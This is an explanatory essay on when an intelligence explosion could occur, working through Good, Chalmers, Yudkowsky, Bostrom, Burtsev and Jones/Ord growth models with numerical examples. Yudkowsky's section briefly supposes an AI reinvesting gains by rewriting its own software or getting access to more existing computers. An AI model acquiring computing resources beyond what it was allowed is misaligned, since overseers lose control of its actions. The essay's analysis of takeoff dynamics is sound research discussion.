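# When does an intelligence explosion occur? Returns on improvement, rising difficulty and physical limits

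## What is an intelligence explosion, and what decides whether one occurs?

An intelligence explosion is a sustained, AI-driven acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which each advance speeds up the next. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then serve as better or more numerous researchers. The idea is about sixty years old, but nobody has yet documented an intelligence explosion. It became a practical question when AI systems began to write most of the code at the companies that build them, which happened within the past year according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Those companies now aim to automate all of AI research and development (R&D), so the quantities that decide whether an explosion occurs could be measured.

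### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

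In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later spelled out a step that Good skipped. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than people, then it can design a machine better than itself. Chalmers also quotes the passage in which Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's premises don't specify how much better each successor is, how long it takes to build, or whether the next one is harder to build. Good assumed that repeated improvement would lead to an explosion, but it can also level off. In an example from Chalmers, the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the one before, but even an infinite series of them would never get more than about 21% above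 the original maker.

### The three factors

Three factors decide whether an intelligence explosion occurs. The first is that improvements make further improvements possible, because a better AI system finds changes that its predecessor would have missed, or finds them sooner. The second is that improvements get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. The third is physical limits, which eventually stop the process because finite matter and energy can do only a finite amount of computing. A popular rule of thumb combines the first two factors by saying that self-improvement continues if each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more.

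Accounts that repeat this list usually credit it to Chalmers's Oxford lecture, which they misdate to May 2009. The event page, Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), gives the date as 10 May 2010, and the blog Integral Options (2010) reproduces a notice in which Chalmers still lists Oxford among his upcoming talks. In 2009 he gave a talk called "Simulation and the Singularity" at the Singularity Summit in New York, and he says the invitation spurred him to think further about the subject.

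His published paper arranges the substance of the list differently. Its argument rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let δ be the ratio of the first above-human machine's intelligence to its maker's. If the thesis holds, each machine can make a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and after *n* further rounds the gain is at least δ^*n*. If δ is 1.1, 49 rounds are enough for a hundredfold gain.

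Chalmers then lists three "structural obstacles", any of which would break the loop from the inside:

- Intelligence may have an upper limit, with humans already near it.
- Humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, in which case the first round never happens.
- Returns may diminish, as in the series that ends at 21%.

The upper limit matches the laws of physics in the popular list, and diminishing returns match rising difficulty. He doesn't include the count of "at least one more improvement" in his argument for the explosion or among his obstacles. It may come from the lecture or from whoever summarised it.

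Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, and compared Alan Turing, whom he credits with the computer, with an average person, who would design nothing of importance. But Turing and the average person faced the same problem, so the comparison shows only that ability matters when difficulty is fixed. An explosion requires ability to grow faster than difficulty does. Evidence on whether it can must come from records of how much research effort each further advance has required.

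Chalmers saw that whether the proportionality thesis holds depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. Later analyses mostly use some measure of software quality, such as the amount of computing that a given result requires. That gives them a unit, though Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how best to weigh an AI system that does the same work with less computing against one that does new work.

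Unless physical limits are very close, they determine how far an intelligence explosion goes but not whether it starts, which depends on whether new improvements outpace rising difficulty. Chalmers considered it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near those limits. Chan and colleagues accept that progress will eventually run into computational and physical limits that make returns too low to sustain acceleration, but they call the distance to those limits uncertain.

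### Self-improvement, a faster pace and an explosion

Discussions of the subject often run together three claims of very different strength.

*Recursive self-improvement* is any process in which AI contributes to making better AI, whether or not progress accelerates. A feedback loop of this kind can exist for decades without an explosion. As Chan and colleagues point out, better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Yet the industry has needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

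A stronger claim is that AI gives research *a one-off speed-up*. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research and then improve no further. A doubling of software efficiency that used to take 12 months now takes 6. The next doubling also takes 6 months, or longer if the problems get harder.

*An intelligence explosion* requires the doubling time to keep falling, because each doubling adds to the force that brings about the next.

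The table shows a measure of AI software, such as how much useful work one chip can do, starting at 1. The first doubling takes 12 months in every column.

| Rise in level | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Super-exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 to 4 | 24 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 to 8 | 48 months | 12 months | 6.8 months |
| 8 to 16 | 96 months | 12 months | 5.1 months |
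| Total, 1 to 16 | 180 months | 48 months | 32.8 months |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor every year. Even when it is very fast, it is steady progress rather than an explosion. In super-exponential growth, the proportional growth rate keeps rising. In the last column, each doubling is assumed to take three quarters as long as the one before, close to the 76% in a worked example by Chan and colleagues.

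In that column, the sum 12 + 9 + 6.75 + … never exceeds 48 months, however many terms one adds. By month 48, when exponential growth has reached a level of 16, the super-exponential formula has reached infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and growth that would reach one is *singular*. Super-exponential growth need not be singular. Doubling times of 12, 6, 4, 3, … months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, …) also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the level never becomes infinite.

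No real process reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues note that the equations break down before then, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. An equation that reaches infinity in finite time can therefore describe growth only until it breaks down.

The purest example of singular growth is a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, which Chalmers quotes. In the argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they speed up, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.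 He uses "singularity" for Good's recursive loop, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

Definitions of an intelligence explosion also vary. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines it as a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. A single large jump in pace would nearly meet that definition. But for an explosion that runs on software alone, they also require *self-sustaining acceleration*, a notion from Tom Cunningham and colleagues. This means AI systems must be able to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. The condition excludes acceleration that depends on companies hiring more staff and buying more chips.

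### The inputs of AI research

AI research has four main inputs. Researchers come up with ideas, write code and interpret results. Chips supply the computing power, or compute, for training models, running experiments and operating finished systems. Data gives the models something to learn from. Algorithms, the procedures for training and running models, are both a product of research and an input to later research.

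Hardware progress means more or better chips. Chan and colleagues use "software progress" to cover algorithms, code, data and even how a company organises its research. *Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. A company can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding an algorithm that does the same work on half as many.

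Software improvements feed back into research faster than hardware improvements because they don't require building anything. A company that finds a more efficient way to run its models can use the improvement for research almost immediately, on the chips it already owns, though long training runs still slow the arrival of entirely new models. A better chip has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that typically last years. This difference explains the interest in a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms, data and code would drive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed.

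The loop closes when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and people take decades to raise and train. If AI systems reach the level of expert researchers, companies can get more research labour directly by running more chips. Chan and colleagues estimate how much. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, where a token is the fragment of text a language model produces at each step. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

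The figure assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than present ones. It also counts researchers without allowing for duplication, and that many researchers would repeat a good deal of one another's work. The feedback comes from changes in how many researchers a given amount of computing power can run. Software that needs half the computing power for the same output doubles the number of researchers the same chips can run. Other advances produce a more capable system that takes the same computing power to run, and the calculation is less reliable for these. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, but they call that assumption potentially questionable.

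How much a shortage of data limits AI progress depends on the field. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by using computing power to produce data. A model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. Biology offers fewer quick checks because finding the answer often requires laboratory work. AI research is closer to programming, because an AI agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the result improved.

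Rising difficulty can slow the loop, but so can other constraints that the three-factor list leaves out. Chan and colleagues add limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time however many researchers are available. In each case, AI multiplies one input while another stays the same. Twenty million AI researchers would need chips to run on, and their experiments would compete for the same chips.

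## What does it mean for each improvement to produce at least one more?

The rule of thumb that each improvement must lead to at least one more has the same form as the condition for a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some escape or get absorbed by other material, and the rest split more nuclei. The outcome depends on the average number of further fissions each fission causes, which physicists call the multiplication factor, *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out; at exactly 1, it continues at a steady level; and above 1, it grows.

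In research, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. The table starts with 100 improvements in round 0.

| Successors per improvement | Number in round 10 | Number in round 25 | Total up to round 25 | Total if rounds never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 7 | 935 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 2,600 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 259 | 1,083 | 10,918 | No limit |

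In the first row, the series 100 + 90 + 81 + … adds up to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,000. A process that dies out can still produce many improvements before it stops. The first 100 improvements here lead to 900 more, and they would lead to 9,900 more if each improvement had 0.99 successors.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts how the first nuclear reactor went through both regimes in one afternoon. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 from uranium and graphite bricks, with rods that absorbed neutrons to hold the reaction back. As the team drew a rod out six inches at a time, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, and a reactor with *k* below 1 multiplies that supply by a fixed factor, 1/(1 − *k*). Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, which raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level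 doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

Human researchers are like the spontaneous neutrons. Suppose they find 100 improvements in every round, and AI systems turn each improvement into 0.9 more in the next round. The number of improvements per round rises from 100 to 190, 271 and 344, and eventually levels off at 1,000. Progress ends up ten times as fast as without AI, but this is a one-off speed-up, not an explosion.

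### Why counting is not enough

Unlike fissions, which are much alike, improvements differ in size. Suppose the number of improvements grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, but each improvement is 0.9 times as large as those in the round before. If the first round has 100 improvements worth one unit each, it brings 100 units, the next brings 99, and the one after that about 98. Twenty-five rounds after the first, a round has 1,083 improvements, but they are worth only 78 units in total. The number of improvements per round grows without limit, yet the total gain across all rounds never exceeds 10,000 units.

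We should therefore multiply the number of successors by their relative size and compare the product with 1. Here the product is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the gain per round shrinks by 1%. Conversely, with 0.9 successors per improvement, each 1.2 times as large, the gain per round grows by 8% even though the number of improvements falls.

Another weakness of counting is that a team can describe the same change to a training procedure as one improvement or as five. Measuring the gain avoids this, but the choice of unit then matters. Suppose software starts at a level of 1,000 and each improvement adds one unit. If the first round has 100 improvements and each leads to 1.1 more on average, the first three rounds add 100, 110 and 121 units, raising the level to 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331. The level grows by a steady 10% a round, so it does not accelerate in the sense that an intelligence explosion requires,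 even though each improvement leads to more than one other.

If each improvement raises the level by 0.1% and leads to exactly one more, each round of 100 improvements multiplies the level by about 1.105. The level then doubles about every seven rounds for as long as this continues. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more on average, the first doubling takes about 5.5 rounds, the second 3.6 and the third 2.7.

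Progress keeps up its pace if each improvement produces at least one more. An explosion requires each improvement to produce *more* than one other of the same proportional size, assuming every round takes equally long.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers does measure gains in proportion. His premise that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence amounts to the claim that *k* is at least 1, counting each generation of machines as a round. If the increase is exactly proportionate, intelligence grows exponentially from one generation to the next. That is enough for his conclusion that machines would reach superintelligence, because exponential growth gets there eventually. To argue that they would get there soon, he adds the assumption that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also suspects that a 10%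 gain would lead to a next gain well above 10%, which would make the growth super-exponential.

His formal version doesn't require a general notion of intelligence, only some capacity, such as programming ability, that meets two conditions. People must be able to build a system that has more of it than they do. And among that system's descendants, one with 10% more of the capacity must be able to create systems with at least 10% more of it. Chalmers points out that this only has to hold within one family of designs, and only for enough generations to get far beyond the human level. But an explosion in programming ability would raise other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it, or that better programmers can build systems that have them.

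The premise can fail because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. In his reply to critics, Chalmers reports a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers says that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. He allows that designing AI may differ from teaching in these ways. But Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so its form can't be what makes it convincing.

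The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument excludes such a series by stipulating a minimum gain for every generation. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real systems would achieve the minimum. Chalmers thinks his case may depend largely on the proportionality premise, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) later called the growth assumptions scientifically implausible and argued that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism.

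If the premise fails, the total improvement depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first gain is 10%, and each later gain is 90% as large as the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains add up. The infinite series then equals ten gains of the initial size, and intelligence levels off at 2.6 times its starting value. If each gain is 98% as large as the last, the series equals fifty gains of the initial size, or a factor of about 117. This process would never accelerate, but it would still reach a hundredfold gain in 168 generations, compared with 49 if every gain stayed at 10%.

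### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats the same question as one about investment. An AI system can work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and any of these lets it do more or better work, which it can then reinvest. He calls the yield *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, and he uses a reactor's *k* to outline three positions on how large these returns are.

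When *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for expecting this is that most problems have so many possible solutions that each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI system that invests an amount of work *w* in itself would then gain only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the first investment yields about 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). Adding that to the original 1,000 and investing again yields about 6.915, and the yield hardly increases after that.

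Chess gives this position some support. With exponentially more computing power, an unchanged program can look only linearly further ahead, and its rating rises linearly too. But Yudkowsky also notes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware. A linear rise in rating isn't obviously a poor return either, because each equal gain in rating gives the same odds of beating the previous version. Whether returns are diminishing depends on the value of each gain, which in AI research is how much it speeds up the search for the next improvement.

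If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", a scenario Yudkowsky tentatively ascribes to the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. In this scenario, replacing some of those people with machines changes nothing fundamental. No single AI system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science, and growth speeds up gradually as machines get cheaper and do more of the work.

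For an "intelligence explosion", Yudkowsky requires *prompt* returns far above 1. He takes the term from reactor physics, where most neutrons are released at the moment of fission but about 0.6% come later, from the decay of the fragments. Fermi's pile passed 1 only with the help of these delayed neutrons. Had it reached 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would have prompt returns if it could reinvest its gains at once, by rewriting its own software or getting access to more existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky's case for this outcome rests partly on human evolution and partly on the fact that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, which would make economic history a poor guide to what happens when researchers can improve themselves.

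Yudkowsky doesn't estimate *k*. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of bricks would take the pile's *k* past 1, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a comparable grasp of how hard it is to improve a mind. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves.

He also warns against using the reactor as an argument by analogy. Uranium bricks don't try to counteract an inserted rod, whereas a rational agent looks for a way around an obstacle and invests where returns are highest. Researchers, human or artificial, can change direction when one line of research stops producing results, so the multiplication factor of AI research depends partly on what they choose to work on.

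Whether each improvement produces at least one more also depends on how capable the AI system is. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on itself. It becomes faster but no better at finding optimisations, so repeating the process achieves nothing. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines the AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than any person and working on many problems in parallel. If even that system couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess was that an explosion would start somewhere between these two levels of ability, well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

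### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks the multiplication factor down into quantities that researchers could in principle measure. He defines capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps are equal proportional reductions in cost. The model then has four main quantities:

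- *Recursive gain* is how much a small step in AI capability would raise the productivity of AI research if nothing got in the way.
- *Operational closure* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- *Frontier hardening* is how much less productive direct research becomes with each step.
- *Delay* is the time before an improvement comes back as higher research productivity.

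Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is recursive gain multiplied by operational closure and divided by frontier hardening. Suppose a small step in capability would make research 8% more productive, three quarters of that gain takes effect, and the next step is 5% harder. The reproduction number is then (8 × 0.75) ÷ 5, or 1.2, and the process amplifies itself. If only half the gain takes effect, the number is (8 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 0.8, even though the AI system is the same. The delay affects how soon amplification shows, but not whether the number is above 1.

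Operational closure is different from autonomy. A company can have high closure even if its staff check and adopt every AI-written change, as long as they do so efficiently. A fully automated process has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation.

The ratio doesn't include the level of effort. In the basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips moves the field faster through both the gains and the growing difficulty, without changing the balance between them. Burtsev allows that more computing power could also change the balance, for instance by raising closure. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification, and a process that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary acceleration. Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee endless growth either, since the ratio falls again if difficulty catches up with the gains.

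Feedback can speed up progress considerably even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number stays under 1 throughout, but the level he labels superintelligence still arrives after 74 years, compared with 96 without feedback. These dates aren't forecasts. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism because existing evidence doesn't identify the recursive gain, the closure or the hardening.

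Cunningham and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by adding up two feedback loops. One runs directly from better algorithms to further algorithmic progress, and the other runs through more capable AI. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the absolute pace of progress by more than 1% through the two loops combined. A rise of exactly 1% would only keep the percentage growth rate constant. A related measure is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

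Burtsev extends his model to several organisations that learn from one another through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each company's gains also produce 0.4 times as much improvement in the other. One unit of improvement in the first company then leads to 0.7 units there and 0.4 in the second, or 1.1 in all. In the next round the total is 1.21, so improvement grows across the two companies, though it would fade in either one alone. For many companies with unequal links, the same test replaces the single reproduction number with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of all the transfers.

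The companies have to learn from each other. If the second company learns from the first but gives nothing back, the combined number stays at 0.7 and the process eventually fades. Sharing also helps only when the companies find different improvements, since one that the receiver already has adds nothing.

In Burtsev's simulations, three organisations with strong links take 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and three that are more secretive take 6.1 years, even though he gives the open group 20% less research effort. He set the strength of the links himself, so the comparison doesn't estimate what openness would do in practice. Still, ignoring such links can mean missing the threshold. Someone who measured only the internal feedback at either of the two companies above would find 0.7 and conclude that self-amplification was some way off, even though the pair had already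 reached 1.1.

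## How does the condition look as a growth equation?

A reproduction number compares one round of improvements with the next. A growth equation describes the same balance continuously, giving the speed of progress at any moment as a function of the progress made so far. It also shows how quickly doubling times shorten above the threshold and lengthen below it.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an informal version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

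rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to do so. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, labels the ratio of the two "true by definition". The ratio cannot be used to predict anything until someone specifies how both quantities change as intelligence rises.

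Bostrom expected optimisation power to climb steeply after what he called *crossover*, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Before crossover, the feedback can be tiny. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and their next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. Google's products would have to help with nearly everything its staff do for the gain to get close to 10%.

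Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through two cases in which optimisation power is a fixed contribution from outside plus a contribution proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall calls that an explosion, though by the stricter definition it is only steady growth. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, it offsets the rise in optimisation power in the long run, and growth becomes linear.

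Benthall objects that Bostrom never mentions this second possibility. That seems too strong, since according to the guide, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from several routes to greater intelligence, including better diet and drugs that enhance thinking. But he thought recalcitrance for AI would probably fall or hold steady around the human level.

Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* puts these cases into one formula. Once the system does nearly all the work on itself, optimisation power equals its intelligence, and the rate of change of intelligence is proportional to intelligence raised to some exponent. The exponent is 1 if recalcitrance is constant and 0 if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls, the exponent is above 1, and intelligence in the formula becomes infinite at a finite date.

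So an explosion requires recalcitrance to fall, but this can happen even while improvements get harder to find. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more *unit* of intelligence, while people who say that research is getting harder usually mean that the next *percentage* gain takes more effort. Suppose a system's level rises from 1 to 4 and the effort per unit halves. A 1% gain is now four times as many units, so it takes twice as much effort as before. Benthall's complaint that Bostrom provides no units is therefore important.

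### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones put the balance into a form that researchers can fit to data. Many earlier models predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow at a faster percentage rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries didn't bear this out. His alternative has this central equation:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

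*A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The two exponents carry the argument:

- λ (lambda) measures how much researchers step on one another's toes. At 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. At 0.6, they do only about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6), because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
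- β (beta) measures the fishing-out of ideas. At 0, a team of fixed size would raise technology by the same percentage every year for ever. At 0.5, the same team manages only half the percentage growth once technology has quadrupled.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

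Steady exponential growth therefore needs more and more researchers. Technology (*A*) grows at a constant rate only if the boost from extra researchers (*L*) exactly offsets the fishing-out of ideas, so λ times the growth rate of *L* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a workforce that grows by 5% a year can sustain technological growth of about 6% a year. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

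The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. When the workforce grows at a steady rate, cumulative research eventually grows at that rate too, so *r* is also the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Economists can estimate *r* from historical records of human research, before AI takes over the work.

### Replacing people with AI

In Jones's law, *L* can stay the same however good the technology gets. AI researchers are different because they run on the software that they improve. Let *C* be the computing power that runs them, and let *A* now stand for the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power can supply. The total is then:

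*L* = *C* · *A*

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens when this replaces the human workforce in Jones's law:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · (*C* · *A*)^λ · *A*^(1 − β) = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Better software now has two opposite effects on the percentage growth rate. It enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and it uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β. With *C* fixed, growth is exponential if the exponent is exactly 1. If the exponent is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises over time. This happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when *r* is above 1.

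If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, software that is 1% better supplies 1% more researchers, who get about 0.6% more done, while the next percentage gain becomes about 0.5% harder. Dividing 0.6 by 0.5 gives an *r* of 1.2. This ratio corresponds to Burtsev's reproduction number, with gains in the numerator and rising difficulty in the denominator. The exponent is 1.1, so a 1% improvement raises the absolute pace of progress by 1.1%, which satisfies the condition Cunningham and colleagues derived.

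Ord uses *r* for the exponent, not for λ/β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, but elsewhere they differ, and in this example they are 1.1 and 1.2.

Ord traces the substitution to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000, who both imagined AI labour speeding up improvements in computer hardware. A similar feedback loop may have operated in human history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years growth had been roughly proportional to population size at the time. When larger populations produce more technology and better technology supports larger populations, the solutions to the equations also go to infinity at a finite date.

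### Growth on either side of the threshold

Each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. In the table, λ is fixed at 0.6, β varies, and the first doubling always takes one month.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Exponent on *A* | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
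| Second doubling | 0.93 months | 1 month | 1.11 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 months | 1 month | 2.55 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 7.5 months | 10 months | 16.7 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 11.2 months | 20 months | 63.9 months |
| All doublings together | 14.9 months | No limit | No limit |

In the first column, the series 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933), so the equation diverges after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. The acceleration is gentle at first, and software has to improve about a thousandfold before the doubling time halves. Someone who observed only the first two or three doublings would have trouble telling the three columns apart.

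In the last column, progress slows but never stops, and still brings a thousandfold improvement in under 17 months. The research organisation Forethought makes a similar point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In its example, *r* is 0.7, no work is duplicated and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

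Forethought also has a toy model without exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

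If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling of the work each time, which would exactly match the growth of the workforce. The value of *r* is about 0.63 if the work triples each time and about 1.7 if it grows by a factor of 1.5.

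*r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If *r* is 1.2 and extra researchers never duplicate work, so that λ is 1, the equation diverges after about 9 times the first doubling time. With the same *r*, that multiple rises to about 15 when λ is 0.6 and about 22 when λ is 0.4. Tom Davidson, who has modelled these feedback loops, uses 0.4 as his median for λ but says there is little evidence to pin it down. When duplication increases, a lower β can keep *r* above the threshold, but the feedback is still weaker.

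### The assumptions behind the equation

The formula *L* = *C* · *A* has no term for people, so it applies only once AI systems can do all of the research. If some tasks still need human researchers, those tasks can slow the rest.

The equation treats computing power as fixed and research labour as the only input that changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the fixed stock of computing power as conservative, because companies would probably add chips and could then run more AI researchers. But experiments also need computing power. Epoch AI warns that if better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power that experiments need, the equation overstates the case for an explosion driven by software alone. The two errors have opposite effects, and the equation doesn't show which is larger.

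The exponents λ and β also stay constant however far software has advanced. Forethought expects *r* to fall eventually, reaching 0 at the physical limits, where more research would bring no progress. The date at which the equation diverges therefore isn't a forecast. The constant exponents are also why progress never stops in the right-hand column of the table. Ord points out that diminishing returns can't halt growth in a power law, whereas growth can easily level off in more flexible equations.

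Forethought gives theoretical and empirical reasons for using a power law. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so steady progress needs growing effort. A typical idea also improves software by a factor, such as two, rather than by a fixed amount. A power law is a simple way to combine these tendencies, with each doubling of cumulative research producing a constant number of software doublings.

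The empirical support for the power law comes partly from manufacturing. In industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding, the cost of each item has tended to fall by a steady percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. But this evidence is about production rather than research, and Forethought concedes that most of its support for the power law is speculative or indirect. It considers the choice of formula one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

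Finally, every gain in the equation feeds back immediately, with no delay for training a new model or testing a change. Infinitely many rounds of improvement can therefore fit into a finite time.

### Efficiency or intelligence?

Ord points out that the model doesn't really describe intelligence. Since *A* is the efficiency of AI software, the equation describes a growing number of researchers who are no more intelligent than the first ones. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, but no variable in the equation represents a better mind.

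Modelling efficiency avoids having to put numbers on intelligence, and Ord suggests that the model may still give a lower bound on what would happen. AI systems that can make themselves more efficient could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably includes both, so an efficiency explosion would be the minimum outcome.

The bound is reliable only if the other assumptions are. If the equation overstates progress because it leaves out experiments, being able to build more intelligent systems may or may not make up the difference. A bound on the amount of research labour also doesn't guarantee a particular level of intelligence. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current kinds of AI systems excel in fields where no algorithm can grade the results. He concludes that the task of actually modelling an intelligence explosion remains.

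The equation can account for better minds by converting them into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. Forethought counts an advance in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This leaves the equation unchanged but requires an estimate of the conversion rate. Some problems may have no such rate, since a thousand average mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would.

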